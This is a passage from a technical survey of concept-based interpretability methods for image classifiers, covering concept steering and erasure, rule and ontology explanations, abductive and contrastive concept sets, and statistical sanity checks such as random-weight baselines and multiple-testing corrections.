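The later layers of a network have learned to process only the activations that the training pictures produced. An intervention can make an activation larger than any picture does, or push it below zero after a ReLU. It can also combine ordinary values in a way that never occurs, such as a strong signal for "passenger train" and none for "passenger car". The network's output is then weak evidence of how it treats real pictures. The label may change because the activations have become meaningless, or stay the same because the later layers don't respond to the strange values.

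Nolting and colleagues checked for this by measuring the distance from each ordinary embedding to its nearest neighbour and taking the 99th percentile as a limit. If a steered embedding was further than this from every ordinary one, they counted it as degraded. When they steered sex at a strength of 16, fewer than 1% of the embeddings were degraded, but at 64 nearly all were. The random directions show how much any push of that size changes the result, and this check adds whether the result still resembles that of a real picture. But it covers only the final embedding. The activations at the ninth layer could be abnormal and still lead to an ordinary embedding, so measuring the distance there as well would be safer.

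The trains' definitions specify which pictures can exist, so they can be used to avoid impossible combinations. To test whether the TypeC network uses length, one can erase the LongTrain signal from a picture of a RuralTrain with three short wagons, since RuralTrains with two wagons also exist. A MixedTrain is less suitable because it is always long, so no picture would correspond to the result. One can also add the LongTrain signal to a train with two short freight wagons. Adding a third freight wagon to a real train of this kind would make it long, but still not TypeC. If adding the signal raises the TypeC score, the network uses length itself as evidence for TypeC.

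### A placebo concept

Another way to keep the activations realistic is to copy them from real inputs. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (November 2026) used this approach in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* to measure how much of a network's output depends on each concept. Their system keeps the early part of a trained network and replaces its final stage with one that computes a vector for each concept and derives the output from these vectors alone. The length of a vector indicates whether the concept is present, and its direction can encode how the concept appears. The method measures effects only in this new stage, so it does not measure how the original network used the concepts.

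One of their tasks is to fly one aircraft behind another, with the concepts "lead pursuit", "lag pursuit", "climb" and "dive". The researchers compare similar situations that differ in one concept, such as climb in one and dive in the other. They build hybrids that take some concept vectors from the first situation and the rest from the second, and record how the output changes with each exchange. For example, when the aircraft dives instead of climbing and "lead pursuit" stays the same, they measure how much exchanging the "lead pursuit" vector changes the output. The reported percentages are shares of such side effects and exclude the direct effect of exchanging climb for dive.

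The researchers also added a placebo, an extra concept that should play no part in the decision. With ordinary training on the task and the concept labels, the placebo accounted for 98.2% of the measured effect. The real concepts were still about as easy to predict as before, and the aircraft flew about as well, so an explanation based on concept accuracy would not have revealed the placebo's influence. A likely reason for this influence is that the labels constrain only a vector's length, which leaves its direction free to carry information about the manoeuvre.

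Rountree and colleagues reduced the problem by adding training goals. One, necessity, requires the output to stay the same when an absent concept's vector is replaced with one for a present concept. Another, sufficiency, requires the present concepts to produce the correct output by themselves. The placebo's share fell to 28.2%, a large improvement, but an equal division among five concepts would give it only 20%.

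The necessity goal is also suited only to tasks in which the absence of a concept is never evidence. For example, it would penalise a TypeC network for correctly changing its output when someone adds a long wagon to a RuralTrain.

On pictures of 200 bird species, the researchers used a simpler measure. They set each of 112 attributes to "absent" in turn and recorded the change in the output. For this test, they compared their system, without the additional goals, with a concept bottleneck model. Their system predicted the attributes with 99.6% accuracy and the bottleneck model with 97.7%. Attributes that the bird had accounted for 91.3% of the effect in their system, compared with 41.6% in the bottleneck model.

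In the bottleneck model, absent attributes had more total effect than present ones because there are so many of them. A bird has only about 7 of the 112 attributes. Each present attribute carried about 6% of the effect, and each absent one about 0.6%. Still, an explanation that lists only the present attributes would omit more than half of what moves the model's output.

### Trivial and non-trivial concepts under each test

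Only some of the tests can distinguish trivial from non-trivial concepts. The table shows the results to expect if the networks follow the definitions of the trains, except in the third row, where the network has learned length as a shortcut.

| Concept and class | Small step along its direction, in pictures of the class | Erasing it from pictures of the class | Adding it to other pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
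| WarTrain, TypeA | score rises in WarTrains | score falls in WarTrains | score rises in all of them |
| ReinforcedCar, TypeA | score rises in WarTrains | score falls in WarTrains | score rises only if there is a passenger car |
| LongTrain, TypeC, as a shortcut | score usually rises | score falls somewhat | score rises even with the wrong wagons |
| LongTrain, TypeC, unused | no more effect than a random direction | no change | no change |

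Sensitivity and erasure give the same results for WarTrain and ReinforcedCar. Erasure tests whether the decision needs the concept, and a WarTrain decision needs both. Only adding the concepts distinguishes them. But for a non-trivial concept, averaging the effect over many pictures can be misleading. If only a tenth of the other pictures contain a passenger car, adding a reinforced car changes a tenth of the labels, and an analyst who sees only the average may conclude that reinforced cars hardly matter. Reporting the effect separately for pictures with and without a passenger car is better.

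TCAV scores have a similar problem within the class. If 60 of 100 TypeA pictures show WarTrains and 40 show EmptyTrains, the sensitivity to ReinforcedCar may be positive for all 60 WarTrains and randomly positive or negative for the other 40, which gives a score of about 0.8. A concept with a weak, inconsistent effect across all 100 pictures could produce the same score.

Erasing a trivial concept can also have no effect, even though the network uses it. Some TypeB trains are both a PassengerTrain and a LongFreightTrain. If the analyst erases only one of these signals, the other keeps the score high, so the analyst would have to erase both. Erasure can also fail if the layer still contains the concept's parts. If the analyst erases the WarTrain signal but leaves the signals for double walls and circles, the later layers may be able to reconstruct it.

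The opposite error is more likely near the output, where the direction for a trivial concept may be almost the same as the direction for the class itself. Moving along it raises the class score and erasing it lowers the score, but any signal that merely copied the class would have the same effects. For TypeA, a more informative test is to erase either double walls or circles at an earlier layer, where each still has its own signal, and check whether both the WarTrain reading and the TypeA score fall.

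## Explaining one decision with several concepts

A train with both a reinforced car and a passenger car is TypeA, but neither car alone is enough. Explaining the label from probe outputs for these two concepts therefore also requires a rule that combines them. An analyst can take such rules from an ontology or learn them from the labels the network gives to many images. They can also do without rules by erasing different combinations of concepts and observing the output.

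### Deriving the class from an ontology

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite work through a picture that their TypeB network classifies correctly. Their probes give three readings: the train is a LongTrain, it is a FreightTrain, and it is not a PassengerTrain. TypeB then follows from four statements:

1. The train is a LongTrain (a reading).
2. The train is a FreightTrain (a reading).
3. A LongFreightTrain is a train that is both long and freight (from the ontology).
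4. A TypeB train is a PassengerTrain or a LongFreightTrain (from the ontology).

In general, let $O'$ be the ontology with the readings added, and let $\varphi$ be the network's output, here "this train is TypeB". A justification is a set $J$ of statements from $O'$ that implies the output, while no smaller part of $J$ does:

$$J \models \varphi \quad \text{and} \quad J' \not\models \varphi \ \text{ for every } J' \subsetneq J$$

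If any one of the four statements is removed, TypeB no longer follows. The reading "not a PassengerTrain" is not in the list because TypeB follows without it. If that reading had been positive, the picture would have had a second justification, made up of "the train is a PassengerTrain" and statement 4.

The researchers looked for justifications for 1,000 pictures of each type, using four concepts per network. They counted a justification as correct if the readings in it were true of the picture.

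| Network | All justifications correct | Some correct | None correct | No justification found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypeA | 85.5% | 14.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| TypeB | 94.2% | 2.1% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| TypeC | 90.6% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Non-trivial concepts make justifications more fragile, because every probe's output has to be right. The probes for LongTrain and FreightTrain were 97.0% and 94.9% accurate. If their errors were independent, both would be right only 92% of the time.

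The ontology may also explain why TypeA had so many mixed results. A train with a reinforced car and no freight wagon must be TypeA, because it is a WarTrain if it has a passenger car, and all its wagons are empty if it doesn't. So if a probe fails to detect the freight wagon in a WarTrain, a false justification appears alongside the correct one. FreightWagon was the least accurate of the four readings for TypeA.

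All the pictures belonged to the type being explained, so the experiment didn't cover trains that a network wrongly assigns to its type. If the probes read such a train correctly, the label would have no justification, and this would usefully warn the analyst. But if a probe partly copies the class signal, its reading may be wrong in the same way as the label, and the ontology would then justify the mistake. Readings can also contradict each other, as when the probes detect both an EmptyTrain and a freight wagon. The analyst would then have to drop one of these readings before looking for a justification.

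De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite warn that their justifications are "not necessarily a representation of how neural networks really reach their outputs". They compare the justifications to the reasons people come up with when asked to explain a choice they have already made. The logical step from the readings to the class happens outside the network. If the TypeC network used length as a shortcut, the method would still name a RuralTrain or a MixedTrain, because the ontology has no way to infer TypeC from length.

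### Learning the rules from the network's labels

An analyst can find such a shortcut without an ontology by learning rules from the network's behaviour. The analyst makes a table with a row for each picture, a column for each concept reading and a last column for the network's label. A learning program then searches for rules that predict the label from the concept readings. If "long train" predicts the TypeC label well, the program can find a rule with that condition.

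*Cause and Effect* (Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili, 2021) learns the rules as a decision tree, which checks one concept at each branching point. A tree for TypeA could first check whether all the wagons are empty. If they are, the answer is TypeA. If not, the tree checks for a passenger car and then a reinforced car, and the answer is TypeA only if the train has both.

No weighted sum of "passenger car", "freight wagon" and "reinforced car" could replace this tree. Adding a passenger car to an empty train with single walls removes it from TypeA, but adding one to a freight train with a reinforced car moves it into TypeA. The weight for "passenger car" would have to be negative in the first case and positive in the second.

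Such a tree is evaluated by its agreement with the network, which is the share of pictures that both label the same way. The true labels are not used, because the tree should reproduce the network's mistakes too. Low agreement suggests that the network uses concepts missing from the list, or that the probes detect the listed concepts poorly.

Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili built one tree for the class "zen garden" in a scene classifier and another for a network that grades arthritis from knee x-rays. In the x-ray tree, signs of disease usually led to higher grades, as a doctor would expect. The article gives no agreement figure for either tree, so readers can't tell how closely the trees match the networks. An overall figure could mislead. If 365 kinds of scene were equally common, a tree that never predicted "zen garden" would agree with the network on about 99.7% of the pictures. Agreement on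 the pictures that the network labels "zen garden" would be more informative.

Each concept also gets a score for how it relates to a class. A concept is necessary if the network assigns the class only to pictures with the concept, and sufficient if it assigns the class to every picture with the concept. The test for a sufficient concept is the same as for a trivial one, but uses the network's labels instead of the true ones. A score of 0.5 means no relation. In one experiment, a network was trained on pictures of dogs captioned "dog" and cats captioned "cat", then half of the test pictures were given the wrong caption. The score for the caption "cat" ruling out the label "dog" was 0.96.

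The paper calls these relations causal, but the scores only compare two outputs on the same pictures. A causal reading is reasonable here because swapping the captions separates the caption from the animal. With ordinary photographs, a high score could reflect only a correlation.

### When the arrangement matters

Sometimes a complete list of the concepts in an image isn't enough to determine its class. The Picasso dataset contains normal faces and faces in which the eyes, nose and mouth have swapped places. Both classes have the same parts, so a rule that distinguishes them has to include the parts' positions.

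Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024), in *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, present a method called CoReX that learns such rules:

1. Trace the class score back through the network, dividing each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. Treat each filter in the last convolutional layer as a concept and keep the most relevant ones.
2. Trace the relevance of each remaining filter back to the pixels and draw an outline around the region it responds to.
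3. Record how the outlines relate to each other, for example that one is to the right of another.
4. Learn rules that separate the pictures the network assigns to the class from the others.

The last step uses inductive logic programming. Given the recorded facts $B$, the program searches for a set of rules $H$ such that $B \cup H$ implies the class for every positive example and for no negative one. It takes one positive example, turns everything recorded about it into a very specific rule, and drops conditions as long as the rule still covers no negative example. It repeats this with the positive examples that no rule covers yet. If it finds no general rule for an example, it stores the example as an exception.

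One rule for telling teapots from vases is that a teapot's spout is to the right of its handle. This rule covers only teapots that face right, so the others need different rules. People chose the names "spout" and "handle" after looking at what the filters respond to.

The rules agreed with the networks on 98.6% to 100% of the pictures. However, Finzel and colleagues appear to have measured this on the same pictures they learned the rules from, and stored exceptions would raise the figure further. To test whether the networks need the concepts in the rules, they switched off the filters below the relevance threshold, then also those that appear in the rules, and measured the F1 score each time.

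| Classes | Filters in the rules | F1 with irrelevant filters off | F1 with rule filters off too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal and scrambled faces, training pictures | 44 | 0.992 | 0.299 |
| Normal and scrambled faces, new pictures | 31 | 0.992 | 0.669 |
| Women and men, new pictures | 10 | 0.871 | 0.808 |
| Teapots and vases, training pictures | 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Tumour and healthy tissue, new pictures | 7 | 0.937 | 0.937 |

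For teapots, the rules matched the network's output on 99.7% of the pictures, yet the network did just as well without the filters in those rules. So high agreement isn't evidence that the network needs those concepts. The network did much worse on faces without the corresponding filters, but this drop wasn't compared with the effect of switching off an equal number of other relevant filters. Switching off the filters also removes the parts themselves, so the test can't show whether the network uses their arrangement.

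One rule for recognising women relied on an artefact at the edge of the picture. When Finzel and colleagues prohibited that concept, the program found new rules that covered all the same pictures except one outlier. If different rules fit the network's labels about equally well, an analyst can't tell from the fit which of them the network follows, if any.

### Sets that keep or change the label

Instead of fitting rules to the labels, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, intervene on several concepts at once. They look for two kinds of set:

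- An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that is enough to keep the label when the analyst erases all the other concepts on the list.
- A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the label when the analyst keeps all the others.

"Minimal" means that no smaller part of the set has the same effect. For example, a train with two passenger cars and two freight wagons is a PassengerTrain, a LongTrain and a FreightTrain. If the TypeB network follows the definitions, erasing these concepts gives the following labels:

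| Kept | Erased | Label |
|---|---|---|
| passenger, long, freight | none | TypeB |
| passenger, long | freight | TypeB |
| passenger, freight | long | TypeB |
| long, freight | passenger | TypeB |
| passenger | long, freight | TypeB |
| long | passenger, freight | not TypeB |
| freight | passenger, long | not TypeB |
| none | passenger, long, freight | not TypeB |

The abductive explanations are {passenger}, a trivial concept that is enough by itself to give the label, and {long, freight}, two non-trivial concepts that are enough only together. The contrastive explanations are {passenger, long} and {passenger, freight}, so erasing any single concept leaves the label unchanged.

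Every contrastive set shares at least one concept with every abductive set, because the label can't change while all the concepts in an abductive set stay fixed. The fastest search in the paper uses this fact by picking a small set of concepts that overlaps with every contrastive set found so far, then testing whether that set is enough to keep the label. This avoids trying every combination, of which there are about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 concepts.

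An abductive set must preserve the label whichever of the other concepts the analyst erases. Canizales and colleagues also simplify the search by testing only the case where all the others are erased. This test is enough if restoring an erased concept never changes the label from the original one to another, an assumption they call monotonicity.

The quick test can fail in the trains example. A MixedTrain might include an empty wagon, a freight wagon, a passenger car and a long wagon. If the analyst keeps only "empty wagon" and "freight wagon", the result is a RuralTrain, so the label is still TypeC. If the analyst then restores "long wagon" but not "passenger car", the train can't be a RuralTrain because it has a long wagon, and it can't be a MixedTrain because it has no passenger car. The pair therefore passes the quick test but doesn't guarantee TypeC.

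To see how often this happens, Canizales and colleagues added up to ten random concepts to sets that had passed. The label stayed the same in 53% to 99% of cases, depending on the group of pictures. They consider this good enough to support the shortcut, but "sufficient" is too strong for a set that keeps the label only 53% of the time. Contrastive sets are safer because the analyst directly observes the label change, though it is less certain that they are minimal. The fastest search shrinks a set by removing one concept at a time, and without monotonicity it can miss a smaller set that it would reach only by removing two at once.

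### What the search found and what it cost

The experiments used 150 to 300 common words as concepts, with a direction for each word from CLIP's text encoder. The researchers used a linear map to move the classifier's activations into CLIP's space, erased concepts there, and used another map to move the result back. They explained three models (CLIP itself, a ResNet18 and a VGG19) on photographs of animals and objects and on satellite images.

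One combination of methods found an average of 548 abductive and 1,602 contrastive explanations for each car picture that the ResNet18 labelled correctly. That is too many to read, but most apply to only a few pictures. In each of the four groups of pictures the paper discusses in detail, five or fewer explanations were enough to give every picture at least one, with the best erasure method for that group.

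Keeping only "taxi" preserved the label for 86% of the cars. Keeping only "flight" preserved it for 88% because its reading was negative, so the explanation is the absence of flight. When the VGG19 mistook deer for cars, erasing any one of "traffic", "parking", "van" or "bus" changed the label in every picture.

Some explanations are strange. One for ships combined "boat", "wreck" and "sea" with "sausage", and two for farmland were "fairy" and "coal". The researchers see such cases as signs that a model relies on irrelevant concepts, but the direction for "sausage" may instead respond to something else in the pictures, such as a long, rounded shape. These examples came from CLIP itself, and the linear maps used for the other networks add another source of error. With VGG19, mapping activations to CLIP's space and back, without erasing anything, reduced the measured strength of one concept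 from 0.99 to 0.44.

The search time depends mostly on the erasure method. For 700 pictures, the fastest search took 5 to 10 minutes with either of two simple erasure methods. Trying every set of one or two words took up to two hours. A third method, LEACE, changes the activations so that no linear probe can detect the erased concept, but it needs a new calculation for each combination of concepts. With LEACE, the fastest search often reached the ten-hour limit without finding a single abductive explanation.

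### A guarantee for every possible activation

Erasing a concept replaces its signal with one particular value. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen, 2026) sets the stricter condition that the label must stay the same whatever values the other signals take. The method works with single neurons in the last hidden layer. Their activations must lie between 0 and 1, and the class scores must be weighted sums of those activations.

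Let $a_q$ be the activation of neuron $q$. For a rival class $k$, let $\Delta_q$ be the neuron's weight for the predicted class minus its weight for $k$, and let $\delta$ be the same difference for the constants. If the neurons in a set $S$ keep their values and all the others are free, the smallest possible lead over the rival is

$$\Gamma_k(S) = \delta + \sum_{q \in S} a_q \Delta_q + \sum_{q \notin S} \min(0, \Delta_q)$$

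The set guarantees the label if this lead is positive for every rival. Suppose there is one rival and three neurons, with activations (0.9, 0.8, 0.2), weight differences (3, 1, −1) and $\delta = -1$. The actual lead is 2.3. If only the first neuron keeps its value, the worst case sets the second to 0 and the third to 1. The lead is then −1 + 2.7 − 1 = 0.7, which is still positive, so the first neuron is sufficient.

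To find a minimal set, the method starts with all the neurons fixed and releases them one at a time as long as the guarantee holds. This works because fixing another neuron can never reduce the worst-case lead. Canizales and colleagues have to assume this monotonicity, but here it follows from the formula.

The sets that meet this guarantee are large. On pictures of cats, dogs and birds, they contained on average 354 to 434 of the 512 neurons, depending on the order in which neurons were removed. The search took 5 to 331 milliseconds per picture. One likely reason for the large sets is that the guarantee also covers combinations of activations that no picture produces.

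The neurons have no names, so Hoarau and colleagues show each set as a heatmap that marks where the evidence is but doesn't name it. To meet the conditions, they built their network with a sigmoid function that keeps the activations between 0 and 1. Most existing networks use ReLU activations, which have no upper limit, so one would have to estimate the limits from sample pictures and accept a weaker, statistical guarantee.

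### Why one class and not another

A contrastive explanation can change the label to any other class, but people often want to know why the network didn't choose a particular alternative. To answer this, Herdt and Otero Baguer extended a method that explains a single class. For a single class, they take up to 60 pictures with that label and keep the activations at the positions that raised the class score. They factorise these activations into six components, much as CRAFT does, and illustrate each with the picture crop that matches it best.

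To test whether the six components are enough, the researchers joined the six crops into one picture and ran the network on it. They took crops only from pictures that the network had labelled as something else. For "basketball", these included pictures labelled "volleyball", "racket" and "wooden spoon". A ResNet50 gave the combined picture the intended label for 710 of 1,000 classes. They didn't test smaller combinations, so in some cases a single crop may have been enough.

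These explanations can be almost identical for similar classes. In a ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial examples, the components for both "Alaskan malamute" and "Siberian husky" showed mainly noses, eyes and ears. To contrast two classes, the researchers train a linear classifier to separate the activations that support one class from those that support the other. They then factorise only the activations on one side of the boundary, giving more weight to those further from it.

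With this method, three of the six components for "malamute" showed paws on grass, grass, and what looked like the tops of people's heads. The combined crops had a malamute probability of 0.50, up from 0.14 for the original explanation. To test the heads component, the researchers pasted a person into the corner of 60 pictures that the network had labelled "husky".

| Change to the picture | Husky probability | Malamute probability |
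|---|---|---|
| none | 0.377 | 0.203 |
| person pasted in | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| black patch of the same shape | 0.342 | 0.189 |

The black patch shows that covering part of the picture isn't what raises the malamute probability. However, all 60 pictures seem to have had the same person pasted in, cut from a picture the network had labelled "malamute". Something else about that cut-out, such as its colours, may have raised the probability. Repeating the test with several people, and with patches of grass, would make the result more convincing.

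Herdt and Otero Baguer also tested the separating directions on many pairs of classes by shifting the activations of one class towards the other. They counted a pair as a success if the label switched to the other class with an average probability of at least 0.1. This happened for 79.5% of the pairs in the adversarially trained network, but only 34.3% in an ordinary ResNet50 and 29.1% in a ResNet34. These results are for the best of ten step sizes, and they were not compared with results for random directions. Because most pairs failed in the ordinary networks, an analyst using such a network should run this test on the two classes in question before relying on the contrast.

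In a medical example, a network distinguished basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, from trichoblastoma, a tumour that looks very similar. One component that favoured carcinoma showed the epidermis, the outer layer of the skin. This agrees with the medical literature, in which the carcinoma is sometimes attached to the epidermis and trichoblastoma never is. When the researchers masked the 20% of pixels that most favoured trichoblastoma in pictures of that tumour, the average peak probability of carcinoma rose from 0.013 to 0.408. The reverse experiment, on pictures of carcinoma, lowered the probabilities of both tumours.

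## Checking for false findings and for usefulness to people

Some methods produce sensible-looking concepts even from networks that have learned nothing, so agreement with expectations is weak evidence. This applies to the epidermis component in the skin cancer example, which is convincing because it agrees with the medical literature. An analyst can look for false findings with the following checks, starting with the one that takes the least work.

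| Check | Failure it catches | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the concept labels and retrain the probe | the procedure fits noise | accuracy on new pictures stays above 50% |
| Repeat on the same network with random weights | the signal owes nothing to training | the untrained network does about as well |
| Correct for the number of tests | lucky results | findings disappear at the stricter threshold |
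| Use new negative examples and random seeds | the direction depends on the comparison pictures | the score changes or loses significance |
| Compare the directions of related concepts | one direction stands for several concepts | opposite or unrelated concepts point the same way |
| Repeat in other layers | the result holds in one layer only | the effect is positive in one layer and negative in another |
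| Map the direction's weights over the picture | the direction is tied to a position | the weights gather in one area |
| Alter the pictures slightly | the explanation is easy to manipulate | the concepts change but the label doesn't |

### Shuffled labels

The analyst shuffles the labels "stripes" and "no stripes" among the example pictures and retrains the probe. Accuracy on the training pictures may stay at 100%, but on new pictures it should fall to about 50%.

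If accuracy doesn't fall to about 50% when the labels are shuffled, the test pictures have probably influenced the procedure, often through the choice of layer. With 100 test pictures and shuffled labels, each layer's accuracy varies around 50% with a standard deviation of five percentage points. If an analyst tries 12 layers whose errors are independent, the best one will reach about 58% on average by chance.

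Shuffling the labels breaks every link between them and the pictures, so it can't show whether a probe detects the class instead of the concept. Checking for that requires the class-readout baseline.

### Networks with random weights

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a December 2025 position paper, lists similar results from AI research, including probes and sparse autoencoders that gave plausible findings on networks with random weights.

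In one of the paper's experiments, linear probes tried to read from BERT, a language model, whether a film review was positive. Every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The comparison uses this p-value:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks with } T_b \ge T}{B + 1}$$

Here $T$ is the probe's accuracy on the trained network, $T_b$ is its accuracy on random network $b$, and $B$ is the number of random networks. If none of 20 random networks matches the trained network's accuracy, $p$ is 1/21, or 0.048. If one does, $p$ is 2/21, or 0.095.

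An image classifier's activations also retain much of the information in the input picture before any training. *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (Schneider and Vlachos, 2022) presents ClaDec, which trains a decoder to rebuild the input picture from a layer's activations. Schneider and Vlachos then trained a new classifier on the rebuilt pictures. When the activations came from an untrained network, which labeled only 10% of pictures correctly itself, the new classifier reached 85% accuracy. Fully training the original network raised the new classifier's accuracy to only 89.5%.

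A concept that fails this check may still matter to the network. Random filters respond differently to red and blue pictures, so a probe can probably read "red" from an untrained network, but a trained network may still rely heavily on red. The failure only means that training didn't make the concept easier to read. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the same point about parts of speech, which a probe can largely read from BERT's input before any layer has processed it. Studies should report how much better the probe does on the trained network than on the random ones.

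Besides random weights, another possible control is to rotate the activation space at random, which mixes the neurons but preserves all distances. This is a useful check on neuron labels, because if the mixed neurons get equally good labels, there was nothing special about the original ones. It is useless for an ordinary linear probe, which can rotate its boundary in the same way and lose no accuracy.

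### Explanations as estimates

More broadly, the paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with assumptions and a margin of error. Researchers would state which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure error. They would then measure and report how much the result varies, for example by repeating the analysis on resampled pictures, and compare the result with suitable random controls.

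More data can't settle which explanation is right if several fit equally well. The paper illustrates this with a tiny network in which two signals, $A$ and $B$, both copy an input that is 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either signal is 1, so each signal still gives the right output when the other is switched off. "The network uses $A$" and "the network uses $B$" therefore both reproduce the output perfectly, and they are equally short, so a preference for short explanations can't decide between them. A researcher can test them by setting $A$ to 1 while the input is 0. The output becomes 1, which rules out the explanation that only $B$ matters. Setting $B$ to 1 instead rules out the explanation that only $A$ matters, so the network uses both.

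Real networks have many such redundant paths, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate them. Until those interventions are known, the paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits. For a train that is both a PassengerTrain and a LongFreightTrain, this means giving both as reasons for TypeB.

### Two hundred concepts at the 5% level

If an analyst tests 200 concepts at the 5% level and the network uses none of them, 10 will still pass on average. If the tests are independent, the chance that none passes is $0.95^{200}$, or about 1 in 28,500.

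If the network uses 20 of the concepts and the test detects 80% of those, the analyst gets 16 real findings and, on average, 9 false ones from the other 180 concepts. That makes 36% of the list wrong. Testing each concept in 5 layers for 10 classes requires 10,000 tests, which would produce about 500 false findings if the network used none of the concepts.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 200 tests, the threshold becomes 0.00025 and the expected number of false findings drops below 0.05. However, the test also misses more real findings. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position $k$ at which the p-value is at most $0.05\,k/200$, and accepts the first $k$ concepts. This limits the expected share of false findings to 5% if the tests are independent.

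Both corrections affect how many random networks the analyst needs. With $B$ random networks, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so reaching 0.00025 takes 3,999 networks. With 100 networks, the smallest p-value is 0.0099, which passes Benjamini–Hochberg only if at least 40 of the 200 concepts reach it.

Corrections address false findings that arise by chance, but false findings can also be systematic. In an untrained network, the CAVs for stripes may all point in similar directions because they were all computed from the same positive pictures. In the last hidden layer, their TCAV scores for a class may then all be 1, or all be 0, and the usual t-test will find a highly significant difference from random directions. No correction removes this difference, but other untrained networks would give equally extreme scores.

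### New negative examples

The choice of negative examples can change what a CAV means. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) studied a ResNet50 that detects melanoma, training 30 CAVs per concept on different random samples of negative pictures. For dermatologists' concepts, such as irregular streaks, the probes were only 50% to 65% accurate. Accuracy rose to between 60% and 75% when the negatives were pictures that experts had labelled as lacking the feature. Probes for possible confounders, such as a ruler in the picture, reached 80% to 90%.

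The better medical probes gave plausible TCAV scores, but their directions did not make sense. Irregular signs scored high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and many scores agreed between layers. However, the CAV for regular vascular structures was most similar to the CAV for their opposite, irregular vascular structures, with a cosine similarity of 0.11. Its similarity to every other concept was zero or negative. This pattern disappeared when the negative examples were random. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful TCAV scores.

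Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the similarity came from the shared negative pictures. If both CAVs separate pictures with visible blood vessels from pictures without them, both partly represent blood vessels. Using the regular structures as negative examples for the irregular ones would make the probe learn the difference between them. A similarity of 0.11 is small, so the case against these scores rests as much on the low accuracy as on the odd similarities. Still, a user who had checked only significance and agreement with medical knowledge would have accepted the scores. Nicolson and colleagues list the earlier skin lesion study by Lucieri and colleagues among the studies that could have benefited from such checks.

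### Entangled concepts

To study overlapping concepts, Nicolson and colleagues created a dataset called Elements, with pictures of small objects whose colours, shapes and textures they chose. In one version, all combinations were equally common. In a second, every red object was a triangle, but some triangles were other colours. In a third, every triangle was red as well. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" were more similar in each successive version. In the third, they were nearly as similar to each other as CAVs trained repeatedly for the same concept.

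This changed which concepts had high TCAV scores across several layers for the class "striped triangles". In the first version, only "stripes" and "triangle" did. In the second, "red" also scored highly, although colour isn't part of the definition. The researchers think it unlikely that the network used red, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles. But when only triangles are red, red is good evidence of a triangle, so a network could use it as a supplement without making mistakes. A picture of a striped red square would test this.

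The recommended check is to list which concepts should be related and compare the list with the cosine similarities between their directions. Some overlap is correct, but similarities that the concepts' definitions don't explain are a warning sign. A WarTrain always has a reinforced car, so those two directions should be similar, while EmptyTrain and PassengerCar exclude each other and should point apart. In Elements, the CAVs for mutually exclusive colours often pointed in partly opposite directions, so the direction for "red" also meant "not blue" and "not green".

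### Layers that disagree

A CAV belongs to a single layer, and Nicolson and colleagues asked whether CAVs from two layers can have the same effect. Let $f$ be the part of the network between the layers, $a_1$ the activations in the earlier layer, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ the two CAVs. The effects are the same if, for every picture,

$$f(a_1 + v_1) = f(a_1) + v_2$$

They prove that this requires $f$ to be the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats exactly with every step of $v_1$. Ordinary layers are very unlikely to have this form. In a ResNet-50, the CAVs for stripes in neighbouring layers did not satisfy the equation, and neither did a second vector optimised to satisfy it as closely as possible. The CAVs did match better than random directions.

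TCAV scores for the same concept and class can contradict each other across layers. In a network trained on Elements, "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although probes could identify shapes from every layer with over 93% accuracy. In the ResNet-50, only the result from a late layer suggested that stripes raise the score for "tiger".

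To measure how consistent the layers are, the researchers took the share of layers whose score is above the average for random CAVs, subtracted 0.5, doubled the result and ignored its sign. If three of four layers are above the average, the consistency is 0.5. The mean consistency was 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 for 16 concepts and 6 classes of ImageNet. If four layers fell above or below the average at random, the mean would be 0.375. Layers therefore mostly agree, but consistency was 0.5 or lower in 23% of cases on Elements and 14% on ImageNet.

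Results can differ between layers without being wrong. In Ponomarev and Agafonov's train networks, the signal for an empty wagon faded in later layers as EmptyTrain became readable, so a strong effect in early layers and none in later ones could be correct. A change from positive to negative is harder to explain this way. It may arise because the probe's direction has to cancel out other features that differ between layers. Testing several layers is good advice, but an analyst should also report every layer tested, since picking the most striking one brings back the problem of multiple tests.

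### Directions tied to a position

If the probe's input lists the activations at every position, the probe's direction (the CAV) can depend on where the concept appears. To check for this, Nicolson and colleagues arrange the CAV's weights in the same grid as the activation maps and compute the length of the weight vector at each position. If a position has weights 3 and 4 in two channels, the length is 5. Roughly equal lengths across positions mean that the CAV doesn't depend on location. Averaging each activation map before training the probe avoids the problem.

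For the confounder "dark borders" in the skin pictures, the weights were largest at the top. The researchers suspected a bias in the example pictures, so they flipped the pictures at random and retrained the probe. It became more accurate, but the weights stayed almost as uneven, which suggests that the network itself represents dark borders unevenly. The researchers also deliberately trained CAVs on concepts at specific positions. For a class defined as "striped triangles on the left", a CAV trained on stripes at the left had a high TCAV score, while one trained on stripes at the right often did no better than random CAVs. Such a difference shows that a network treats the same object differently depending on its position.

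### Changing the explanation but not the label

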